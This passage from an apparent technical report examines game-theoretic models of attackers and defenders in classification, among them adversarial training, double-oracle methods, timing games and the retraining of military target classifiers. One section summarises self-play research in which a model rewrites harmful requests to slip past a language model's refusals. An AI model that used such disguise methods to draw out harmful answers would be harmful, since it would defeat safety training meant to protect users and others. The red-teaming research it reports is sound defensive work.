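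No-regret learners are less protected in games that are not zero-sum. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) showed that under mild assumptions an opponent can earn nearly as much per round against any no-regret learner as it would by leading a Stackelberg game. In some games the opponent can keep earning more than that if the learner uses one of several popular methods. A learner can prevent this extra gain by meeting the stricter standard of low regret on each set of rounds in which it chose a given option.

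In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) studied a learner that knows how likely each type of opponent is but not which type it faces. They found an efficient way to construct the best no-regret method for this learner, assuming the opponent knows the method and plans ahead. A defender could use such a method without the attacker's cooperation, but would need good estimates of what attackers want.

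### Adversarial training that flips its weights

Adversarial training can cycle too, although one developer controls both the simulated attacker and the classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022). In their model, an object's label y is 1 or −1, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε. Features with |μᵢ| greater than ε are robust because the attacker can't move their average past zero. The others are non-robust.

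In each round, the attacker makes the most harmful shift against the current classifier, and the defender then retrains completely on the shifted data. Suppose a non-robust feature has μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and y = 1 means a threat. The classifier starts with a positive weight on the feature, so the attacker lowers it by 0.02 in threats and raises it by 0.02 in harmless objects. Threats now average −0.01 and harmless objects 0.01, so retraining gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then reverses its shifts, which brings the threats' average to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

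Balcan and colleagues proved that if the classifier has enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, its weights never converge. Yet the game has a pure equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores the non-robust features. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts a non-robust feature by only 0.01 of the 0.02 allowed, so that both classes average zero and the defender has no reason to use the feature. A full shift would overshoot and leave a difference between the classes that the next classifier could exploit.

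The proposed cure, which Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training, is to

minimize, over w, E[max(0, 1 − y w · x + ε Σ|wᵢ|)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The term ε Σ|wᵢ| is the most the attacker can lower a threat's score or raise a harmless object's score when the weights are w. The defender thus considers the attacker's reply to every possible set of weights, as the leader does in a Stackelberg game, instead of training against the reply to its previous weights.

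One test used a single robust feature, which was right 70 percent of the time, and 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100 percent accuracy on unaltered data and 0 percent under attack, while optimal adversarial training scored 70 percent in both cases. On handwritten zeros and ones with an attack budget of 64/255, optimal adversarial training reached about 80 percent accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared with 20 percent for alternating training.

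The difference depended on how thoroughly the classifier retrained in each round. With one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well. Alternating training lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy with two steps and almost 20 with three. Adversarial training of deep networks usually takes a single small step on each batch of images, so it probably avoids much of this problem. The fix is also hard to apply to those networks, because they have no simple formula for the most harmful change.

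### When repeated retraining settles

A developer can write down the simulated attacker's reply, but a defender facing real attackers sees only how the data change after each new classifier. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining settles in this situation. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. In each round, the defender trains the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is stable if this retraining leaves it unchanged.

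Retraining converges to a single stable model if

s < γ/β.

Here s is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that the data move at most s times as far as the model's parameters do. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most sβ/γ, so the condition requires the sensitivity to be small relative to the curvature of the loss.

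In a simple invented example, θ is the weight that a spam filter gives to a suspicious word. The more weight the word gets, the less spammers use it, and the less the next filter should rely on it. If the best weight for the next filter is

θ(t+1) = 1 − kθ(t),

then k measures how strongly the spammers react. With a squared loss, γ equals β and the sensitivity is k, so the condition becomes k < 1. Starting from a weight of 0, the filter's weights are as follows.

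| k | Successive weights | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … | Settles at 2/3 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Alternates forever |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488, … | Swings grow without limit |

The stable weight is 1/(1 + k). Each round of retraining multiplies the weight's distance from this value by k and moves the weight to the other side of it. For k = 1.2, the stable weight is about 0.45, but retraining moves the weight further from it each round. In practice, the swings would stop growing once spammers had dropped the word entirely or used it as often as they could.

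The defender alone can end these swings by moving only halfway from the old weight to the newly trained one. With k = 1, the weight then goes from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, and halfway steps converge for any k below 3. Halfway steps don't help if attackers react all at once. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the best next value of θ is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so no stable value exists. Spammers can react this way because they only need to get below a threshold. The 2004 spam game had attackers of this kind and alternated between two outcomes.

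A defender can make convergence more likely by penalizing large weights, which raises γ, or by making changes harder for the attacker, which lowers s. The condition for a unique equilibrium in the Nash prediction game depends on the same two factors, through λ and ρ. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could alter 3 of their 10 features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants made small changes but did not settle when they made large ones.

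*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that the only stable model can be the one with the highest loss on the data it produces. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 − zθ and deploying θ produces data z = 0.75θ. Retraining sets θ to z, so θ shrinks by a quarter in each round and approaches 0. But the loss of a deployed model is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. The condition for convergence holds here, since γ = β = 1 and s = 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the best one when the sensitivity is low enough.

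The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. This assumption fails if attackers have learned something in between. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, evidence from real deployments is scarce because an institution sees only the reaction to the model it deployed, and people may take years to respond. Most experiments therefore add a simulated reaction to an existing data set.

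### Three long-run outcomes

With a fixed list of options, a contest can settle in the defender's favor, settle in the attacker's favor, or cycle. The cycling can be irregular or even chaotic when the two sides together have more than two quantities to adjust.

The defender does well in a steady state if some features distinguish the classes reliably and are hard for the attacker to change. The equilibrium classifier of Balcan and colleagues works because one feature survives the attack, and the classifier is only as accurate as that feature. A credible commitment can also help the defender do well in a steady state. In the inspection game, committing to an inspection rate just above 20 percent stops the attacks.

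If the attacker can easily change every useful feature, play may settle just as firmly in the attacker's favor. In the sensor example, a budget of 1.5 lets the attacker make threats indistinguishable from harmless objects, so retraining does not help. The detection rate alone can be misleading. In the malware example, the detector catches nothing at equilibrium, but the threat of detection still keeps the defender's loss at 150 instead of 600.

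Cycles arise when each defense has an easy countermeasure that leaves the attacker open to a different defense. They are more likely if both sides respond fully to the latest change and if a small change in the classifier can make attackers switch methods. Which side gains depends largely on how long each takes to respond. In the two-detector game, if both sides respond to each other's latest choice equally quickly, detection averages 0.6, close to the equilibrium value. The average drops to 0.45 if the defender takes three times as long as the attacker, and rises to 0.75 if the attacker takes three times as long as the defender.

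A new option for either side can start or end a cycle, or change where play settles. Suppose the attacker in the two-detector game develops a net that lowers the thermal detector's probability of detection to 0.3 and the shape detector's to 0.35. The defender now does best to run the shape detector all the time, the attacker does best to use the net every time, and the cycle ends with detection at 0.35. If the defender then buys a radar that finds a vehicle under any of the three disguises with probability 0.95, play settles again, this time in the defender's favor, and stays there until the attacker finds a way to hide from radar.

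## Computing equilibria by adding one strategy at a time

In the two-detector game, replying to the opponent's latest choice leads to an endless cycle because each side ignores the other's earlier choices. A developer who simulates both sides can instead keep a list of each side's past strategies. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced the double-oracle algorithm, which uses such lists, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. An oracle here is a procedure that finds one side's best response to a given mixed strategy of the other side.

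Each side's list starts with at least one strategy. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game in which each side can use only the strategies on its list.
2. Find each side's best response to the other's mixed strategy, searching all the strategies of the full game.
3. Add the two best responses to the lists, or stop if both are already there.

The method suits classification because adversarial training already provides an approximate oracle for each side. Li and Vorobeychik's 2014 method for spam filters was a one-sided version that kept a growing list of only the attackers' disguises.

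### Bounds on the value

The best responses also show how far the current solution can be from the equilibrium. If the defender's current mixed strategy detects at least 40 percent of vehicles whatever the attacker does, the value of the game is at least 0.4. If the attacker's current mixed strategy limits every detector to detecting at most 90 percent of vehicles, the value is at most 0.9. The table shows the algorithm on the two-detector game, starting with the thermal detector (A) and the disguise against it.

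| Round | Listed detectors | Listed disguises | Value of the small game | Bounds on the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Against A | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 2 | A, B | Against A | 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 3 | A, B | Against A, against B | 0.608 | 0.608 to 0.608 |

In the first round, the defender's best response is the shape detector, B, while the attacker already has its best response to A. In the second round, the defender uses only B, so the attacker adds the disguise against B. After the third round, neither side can improve.

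In a finite game, the algorithm must stop because every round except the last adds a new strategy. When it stops, both best responses are already on the lists. Each side's mixed strategy is optimal among the listed strategies, so its best response can't improve on it, and neither can any other strategy in the full game. The two mixed strategies are therefore an equilibrium of the full game, and both bounds equal its value.

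The algorithm often finishes before it has listed every strategy. Suppose the attacker also has the net that lowers detection to 0.3 for the thermal detector and 0.35 for the shape detector. Once the defender switches to the shape detector in the second round, the attacker's best response is the net rather than the panels. The algorithm stops in the third round with the shape detector against the net and detection at 0.35, and it never lists the panels. In the worst case it has to list every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three.

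McMahan and colleagues tested the double-oracle algorithm on a robot that has to cross a room where an opponent has hidden sensors. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the algorithm took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. Solving the whole game at once took 8,713 seconds, partly because the standard solver was running out of memory. On a smaller grid with 328 placements, the double-oracle algorithm took 8.4 seconds and solving the whole game took 104.2 seconds.

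### Continuous choices

If a cut-off or a perturbation can take any value in a range, the lists of strategies may grow forever. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, proved that the algorithm can still approximate an equilibrium in zero-sum games with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded sets of options. For any ε above zero, it finds a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than ε by switching, and does so in finitely many rounds, though it may reach an exact equilibrium only in the limit. The theorem covers smooth losses but not the error rate, which jumps when a label changes.

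The bounds don't have to tighten in every round. In one of the games that Adam and colleagues solved, one side chooses x to raise 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y and the other chooses y to lower it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. The game's value is −0.48. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, the lower and upper bounds are −1 and 0 in the first round, −1 and 0.125 in the second, and −1.83 and −0.22 in the third. The gap widens at first, but every bound is valid, so a developer can keep the best ones found so far, which after three rounds are −1 and −0.22.

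### Fictitious play against universal perturbations

Fictitious play, an older method, also uses past choices, but instead of solving a small game, each side plays its best response to the frequencies of the other's past choices. In zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, these frequencies converge to an equilibrium, as *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2018) notes, but convergence can be slow. Starting from the same point in the two-detector game, the defender uses the thermal detector only once in the first eight rounds. Those frequencies guarantee a detection rate of 0.46, whereas the double-oracle algorithm reaches 0.608 in three rounds. Adam and colleagues also found fictitious play slower in their examples.

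In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) used fictitious play to defend image classifiers against attacks that apply the same perturbation to every image. In each round, the attacker finds a universal perturbation that fools the current network, and the defender trains on images altered by the perturbations found so far. Storing the attacker's history takes little memory because each perturbation is the size of one image. Storing the defender's history would require a whole network for every round, so Pérolat and colleagues trained one network to approximate the average of the past ones. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

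The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 16 levels on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 24 on ImageNet. The resulting networks resisted newly computed perturbations much better than ordinary networks. On CIFAR-100, they were almost as accurate under attack as without one. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training gave no protection, probably because 16 levels is more than such training usually allows for. The method also improved resistance to round patches with a diameter of 40 or 50 percent of the image size. Such patches are closer to what someone could stick on a real object, although the tests used digital images.

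### Populations of trained strategies

In games with long sequences of moves, such as an intrusion into a computer network, even one best response may be too hard to compute exactly. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced the exact oracle with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Their method, called policy-space response oracles, is a form of population-based training, in which a program trains against a collection of different opponents instead of one.

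After each round, the developer plays every new strategy against every listed opponent and records the average results in a payoff table. A rule then assigns probabilities to the listed strategies, and each side trains a new strategy against opponents drawn with those probabilities. The method is best-response dynamics if the rule assigns all the probability to the latest strategy, fictitious play if it assigns equal probabilities, and the double-oracle algorithm if it assigns equilibrium probabilities.

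Lanctot and colleagues warned that strategies trained only against an equilibrium may fail in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. A defender trained this way could become unable to handle an old attack that currently has probability zero. They therefore gave every listed strategy a small minimum probability.

Security researchers have begun to use these methods. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) trains approximate best responses for both the attacker and the defender of a computer network, and speeds up training by narrowing the defender's choice of actions.

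### Mixtures of image classifiers

The problem is simpler if the defender already has a fixed set of L classifiers and needs only the best probabilities for using them. In an algorithm by Meunier and colleagues, the attacker responds to the current mixture, the defender measures each classifier's loss on the altered inputs, and probability moves from classifiers with high losses to those with low ones. After T rounds, the best mixture found has an adversarial risk within

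2δ + 2M√(L/T)

of the lowest possible for that set of classifiers. M is the largest possible loss, and δ is a limit on how much an imperfect attack misstates any classifier's loss. With four classifiers and M = 1, 10,000 rounds reduce the second term to 0.04. More rounds do nothing about the first term. If δ is 0.05, the guarantee is still off by 0.1.

Xie and colleagues train the networks and their probabilities together, updating each network by gradient steps and its probability by an exponential rule like the one in no-regret learning. They tested mixtures of two to four networks, mostly with the settings of Meunier and colleagues, who used a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one gradient attack and under that attack combined with another that maximizes a different loss.

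| Training method | Networks | One attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1 | 49.7% | 47.6% |
| Pinot and colleagues | 2 | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 4 | 52.1% | 49.4% |

The four-network mixture gained 1.8 percentage points over a single network but took more than four times as long per training step. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under both attacks from 23.2 to 25.5 percent. The gains are modest, and a defender might do better by using the extra computation for one larger network.

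*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) solves a game with only two options per side. The defender uses either an ordinary or a robust network, and the attacker designs its attack on one of the two types. In the CIFAR-10 equilibrium, both sides choose the robust type, and accuracy under attack is 70.5 percent. In the mixed equilibrium on ImageNet, the defender uses the ordinary network 21.5 percent of the time, and accuracy under attack is 63.9 percent. These results depend on limiting the attacker to two options, since an attacker who designed one change to fool both networks might do better.

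### Language models that attack and defend

Developers of language models face a similar classification problem, because a model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to disguise its purpose, and the defender responds. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer (a miss) or refuses a harmless request (a false alarm).

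Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of an idealized version of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less. Because the defender can always refuse, no prompt can push its score below zero at equilibrium. Another model assigns the scores, so "safe" means only that this model rates the response as safe. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. In their experiments, the method reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95 percent on models that already had safety training.

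Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to treating the game as zero-sum in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. An attacker that gains whatever the defender loses can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about harmful requests. They instead reward the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. They also train the attacker and defender as separate models, because they consider a model that can write attacks unsafe. Their defender resisted adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models and remained useful for ordinary tasks.

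Neither method solves a game over a growing list of past opponents, so the double-oracle proof does not apply and training could in principle cycle. Paulus and colleagues reduce the instability by generating training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) keeps a population, using policy-space response oracles.

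### When the trained attack misses the best response

These guarantees all depend on the oracles. If each trained response is within ε of the best response, the result is within ε of an equilibrium, but ε is usually impossible to calculate for a deep network. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* measures the distance from equilibrium by how much both sides could gain by switching to the responses its oracles find. A measured distance of zero therefore shows only that these oracles found no better response.

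Mistakes by the two oracles have different consequences. If the defender's training misses a better classifier, the defender ends up with a weaker defense, but an exact attack search still measures that defense correctly. If the attacker's search misses a better attack, the defense looks safer than it is. For example, if the search in the two-detector game never finds the net, the algorithm stops at a mixture with a detection rate of 0.608 and reports an equilibrium. An attacker who has the net would reduce detection by that mixture to 0.329, below the 0.35 the defender would get by always using the shape detector.

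Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack had already eliminated the apparent advantage of Pinot and colleagues' mixture. In the table of CIFAR-10 results, the mixture also went from the highest accuracy against one attack to the lowest when Xie and colleagues added a second. The first attack was a poor test because it used the same loss as the mixture's training.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses a safer method, in which the attacker's best responses are exact and only the defender's are trained. Its algorithm stops when the value of the small game no longer improves. This may only mean that the defender's training has stalled, so the paper calls the result an "empirical equilibrium". But if the attacker captures nothing in the solution, the defender can't do better, and the result is a true equilibrium if the payoff estimates are accurate.

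### The cost of a long list

With 20 strategies per side, the payoff table has 400 entries. Adding one more strategy to each side creates 41 new entries, each of which requires new simulations. A defender that randomizes also has to keep every network in memory to switch between them quickly, even though it runs only one at a time. *Learning from Peers* (2025), which trains groups of networks to resist attacks together, reports that four networks are more robust than three but need significantly more computing resources, and notes that three is a common choice.

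A longer list doesn't help against an attack that the oracle cannot produce. For example, an oracle that makes only small changes to each pixel cannot produce a painted truck. The assumed odds of different situations can also be wrong. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) points out that an equilibrium for fixed odds offers no guarantee if the attacker knows which situation has arisen and can influence how often each one occurs. It instead aims to limit the defender's worst-case regret.

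A defender who discovers a new disguise in the field can add it to the list and continue from there. Once the list includes the net, the algorithm drops the thermal detector and raises detection from 0.329 to 0.35.

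## How fast a military classifier is retrained and how fast its adversary adapts

A simulation can add a new disguise to its list in one step, but an army that discovers one in the field may need days or months to update its classifier, and the disguise keeps working until then. Which side does better depends on the retraining interval, which is the time between fielding one version of the classifier and the next, and the adaptation time, which is how long the attacker then needs to field a disguise that works against the new version.

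To field a new version of the classifier, the defender has to notice that the old one is failing, collect and label new data, train and test the new version, approve it and distribute it. The attacker has to notice that the defender is finding its vehicles again, find a new disguise, produce it and get it to the units that need it. The defender usually has more trouble noticing, because a crew knows when a drone has hit its truck, but a drone operator whose classifier missed a truck may never learn it was there.

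Here, Ukraine counts as the defender when its drones hunt for Russian trucks, even though Ukraine is the one shooting. A navy also counts as the defender when it searches for mines.

### Alternating between two detectors

Suppose the defender in the two-detector game switches between the thermal detector and the shape detector at fixed intervals, and the attacker needs 14 days to change its disguise after each switch. For those 14 days the old disguise faces the wrong detector, and the defender finds 90 percent of vehicles. After that, it finds 20 percent if the thermal detector is running and 40 percent if the shape detector is, or 30 percent on average. If T is the number of days between switches, and T is at least 14, then

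average detection = [14 × 0.9 + (T − 14) × 0.3] / T = 0.3 + 8.4/T.

| Days between switches | Average detection |
|---|---|
| 180 | 0.35 |
| 28 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.90 |

Choosing the detector at random with the equilibrium odds gives 0.608. Alternating between detectors does better only if the defender switches more often than about every 27 days, just under twice the attacker's adaptation time. If the attacker needed only 7 days to adapt, the defender would have to switch more often than about every 14 days.

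This attacker does not plan ahead. If it knew the date of the next switch, it could start adapting two weeks early and hold detection to 0.3 throughout. It could also leave the insulation on, which would hold average detection to 0.55 however often the defender switched, the same average as when the defender chooses a detector by coin toss. Predictable alternation therefore beats randomizing only against an attacker who keeps adapting to the current detector. Retraining is less exposed to this problem than switching between two known detectors, because the attacker has not seen the new version and may not be able to prepare for it.

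### Timing games

The calculation leaves out the cost of each update and lets the attacker see when the defender switches. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models a game with costly, hidden moves, in which two players compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by paying for a move, but finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's benefit is the share of time it is in control minus its average spending on moves. For a classifier, the defender would be in control while the current version recognizes the attacker's current disguise.

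In the simplest case, each side moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender moves every 20 days and the attacker every 100. The attacker moves during one in five of the defender's intervals, on average halfway through. It is therefore in control for half of one-fifth of the time, or 10 percent.

These intervals are an equilibrium if a move costs the defender as much as 2 days of control are worth and costs the attacker 10. In general, if the defender's cost k_D is lower than the attacker's cost k_A, the equilibrium is

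- defender's interval = 2k_A,
- attacker's interval = 2k_A²/k_D.

In the example, the attacker is in control 10 percent of the time, but its move costs cancel out that gain, so its benefit is zero. The defender is in control 90 percent of the time and has a benefit of 0.8 after its move costs are subtracted. If the two sides' move costs were swapped, their results would be swapped too.

A defender with a low move cost can do even better by moving slightly more often than every 20 days. The attacker then gets less than 10 days of control per move on average, which is less than the move's cost, so it does best to stop playing. The defender's benefit rises to almost 0.9. As in the inspection game, the defender must keep to its schedule after the attacker stops.

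An attacker that can find out when the defender last moved, however, can move immediately afterward and get nearly 20 days of control for effort worth only 10. To make this not worthwhile, the defender would have to move more often than every 10 days. Or it can draw its waiting times from an exponential distribution, so that the chance of an update tomorrow is the same however long ago the last one was. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that knowing the time of the last move then gives the attacker no advantage. In their experiments, the defender did better by adding a fixed minimum wait before the random one. But if neither side can observe the other's moves, a regular schedule with a random start is better than random waiting times with the same average.

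FlipIt models a classifier update only loosely, because a move in the game always succeeds at once, while an update takes days and may not work. One side may also know more than the other. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a thief can detect a password reset by trying to log in, while the owner doesn't learn from the reset whether anyone had stolen the password. Truck crews have a similar advantage over the defender.

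*FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) lists later versions of the game that limit how often each side can move, and others with several resources, where the attacker must take either all of them or just one. Having to take all of them is like needing a disguise that fools every sensor. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to choose when to move. Evidence from real contests is much scarcer. In 2017, *When to Invest in Security?* reported finding no research that connected timing games to the timing of actual security incidents.

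### Project AMMO

The most detailed public figures on retraining come from Project AMMO, a US program to update the classifiers that underwater drones use to find mines. It involves the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Beck and Plumb (2025), who then headed DIU and the Pentagon's AI office, reported in *DIU and CDAO* that the drones raised false alarms after the Navy moved them to a new location. Updating the model took six months, partly because staff had to fly hard drives from place to place. With new software tools, an update during an exercise took a few days.

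Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* says the exercise took place in fall 2023 and cut the time by 97 percent, which would leave between five and six days. Taylor (2024) reported Beck's earlier account that operators of the Lionfish underwater drone removed its software, mailed it to engineers and got it back six months later. Much of the original delay seems to have come from transport and procedure, which would explain how the Navy could cut it so much.

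Domino Data Lab (2024), one of five companies that supplied the tools, announced in June 2024 that its software had cut retraining from months to weeks. The company counts retraining and deployment separately in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week, an estimate that Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* without comment from the Navy.

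| Source | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and Plumb | One model update, in an exercise | 6 months | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Retraining | Months | Weeks |
| Domino Data Lab | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab | Deployment to the drones | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino's chief operating officer, in Stone | Preparing for another country's mines | A year | A week |

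If deployment starts only after retraining ends, Domino's separate figures add up to 12 days instead of 6. All the figures come from organizations that run the program or sell to it. They measure how long an update takes, not how often a model is retrained, and a navy that can update its model in six days may still do so only once a year.

The update that Beck and Plumb describe was also made in response to a change of seabed, not an enemy's countermeasure. The drones' mistakes were false alarms, which are fairly easy to notice because someone can check the object and find a rock. A mine designed to escape detection would cause misses, which the Navy might not discover until much later.

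In the two-detector example, if the defender starts each update only after a new disguise appears, the time between updates is the attacker's adaptation time plus the defender's response time. With the attacker still taking 14 days to adapt, cutting the response time from 180 days to 6 raises average detection from 0.34 to 0.72. But if the defender also needs two weeks to notice each new disguise, the 6-day update raises average detection only to 0.55.

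The Navy has continued to invest in the program. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that its scope was expanding beyond mines, and the contract that Stone reported a year later was worth up to $99.7 million. Kazianis' *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (2026) reported that in August 2026 US Central Command declared the transit routes through the Strait of Hormuz free of mines, after a clearance operation of four and a half months. That period covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how quickly the Navy updated its classifiers.

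### Ukraine and Russia

Most of the Ukrainian figures cover only one step of a longer process. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train the model. A complete update takes longer, because the team must then train the model and update all the stations remotely.

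CSIS also found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because these are quick to retrain. Changing equipment takes longer. Fitting ZIR, a target-recognition kit, to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. A defender that needed a new sensor to see through a disguise might face a similar delay.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that developers can train models on 5 million labeled frames from the battlefield, and that it constantly adds more. Its software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in the video streams of one military system. The ministry gives neither a retraining interval nor a separate detection rate for disguised vehicles.

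Neither side has published how fast it adapts, whether by retraining classifiers to recognize the striped trucks or by changing the paint. Humphreys estimated in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that Ukraine would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to retrain a classifier. According to TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones*, at least two patterns, one of straight stripes and one of leaflike swirls, appeared on social media within days. But Russian units may have tried both at once, before any classifier had learned to recognize the first. The paint's effect on Russian losses is also unclear. Human operators still fly the drones remotely, according to Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). They may recognize a truck that the classifier misses.

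Other reports show that Russia adapts, but not how long each adaptation takes. Kryzhanivska (2025) wrote in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that new Russian innovations appeared every week, but that is the rate for a whole industry, and a single countermeasure could still take months. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian developers were adding radio detectors to counter Ukraine's interceptor drones, but did not give the time between the first losses and the new equipment. CSIS found that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, though copying a drone is different from evading its classifier. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software to make it harder to copy. This probably also slows adaptation, since an attacker without the classifier has to test its disguises on real drones.

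No one has published a measurement of how long an army takes to adapt to a new version of its enemy's classifier. To measure it, a researcher would need to know when the defender fielded the new version, when the attacker changed its disguise and when detection fell. Ukraine may have some of these dates, but publishing them would tell Russia which disguises worked.

Without that measurement, nobody outside the two militaries can tell whether a 6-day update is fast enough. In the two-detector example, average detection with a 6-day response falls from 0.72 to 0.45 if the attacker can repaint its trucks in 2 days instead of 14. The defender would then do better to randomize.

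### What limits the defender's speed

Even a military with plenty of video may lack the examples it needs. In interviews for Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, more than a dozen AI developers, drone makers and military insiders complained that battlefield data varied widely in quality. One said that labeling and cleaning the data, along with training the model, was always the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. A good disguise makes labeling harder, because the current classifier can't pick out the images that the next one needs. If retraining takes 3,000 images and analysts find 200 a day, collecting them takes 15 days.

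Testing takes time too, especially for rare errors. Suppose a new version labels 1 in 100 ambulances as a threat. A test on 100 ambulances has a 37 percent chance of showing no errors, and the defender needs to test 299 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The defender can collect these images in advance, since ambulances don't change when the enemy changes its paint. Beck and Plumb expect companies to deliver their models with data for regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work.

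A defender under pressure may be tempted to skip these tests. If that shortened the interval in the two-detector example from 28 days to 21, average detection would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. But if one in seven of the hurried updates detected nothing until it was replaced, the average would fall back to 0.6. These averages account only for misses, and a bad update may also cause false alarms that kill civilians.

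Legal review can add further delay. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. It does not mention software updates, so each state has to decide which retrained models need a new review. A month-long review of every version would cancel most of the benefit of a 6-day update. A state could instead approve a range of updates in advance, provided each version passes fixed tests, but those tests might not cover the errors that a new disguise causes.

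Fast retraining also gives the enemy more influence over the classifier, because the newest images show vehicles the enemy chose to display. An army could paint stripes on some of its trucks, wait for the defender to retrain, and then send out the rest without stripes. A classifier trained mainly on recent footage might by then rely on the stripes. Russia could also post misleading pictures on social media, where CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies collect some of their training data.

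The defender can reduce these risks by keeping older images in the training set and comparing each new version with the previous one on data the enemy could not have influenced. It can also keep the previous version on the drone as a backup, though this helps only if someone notices that the new one is failing.

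## Unequal costs of error and the law of war

A military classifier's false alarms can kill civilians, so the defender has to decide how sure it must be before it labels something a threat. It can either assign a weight to each kind of error or set a maximum rate for one kind.

### From four utilities to one threshold

Let p be the probability that an object with the observed features is a threat. In the notation U_C(label, class) of Dalvi and colleagues, where + means a threat, the defender should label the object a threat if

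p U_C(+, +) + (1 − p) U_C(+, −) > p U_C(−, +) + (1 − p) U_C(−, −).

Moving the terms with p to one side gives

p / (1 − p) > [U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −)] / [U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +)].

The numerator is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct label, and the denominator is how much worse a miss is. If a correct label is worth 1, a miss −1 and a false alarm −L, the right side is (1 + L)/2, so p must exceed (1 + L)/(3 + L).

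| False-alarm penalty L | Required odds | Required probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| 100 | 50.5 to 1 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 500.5 to 1 | 99.8% |

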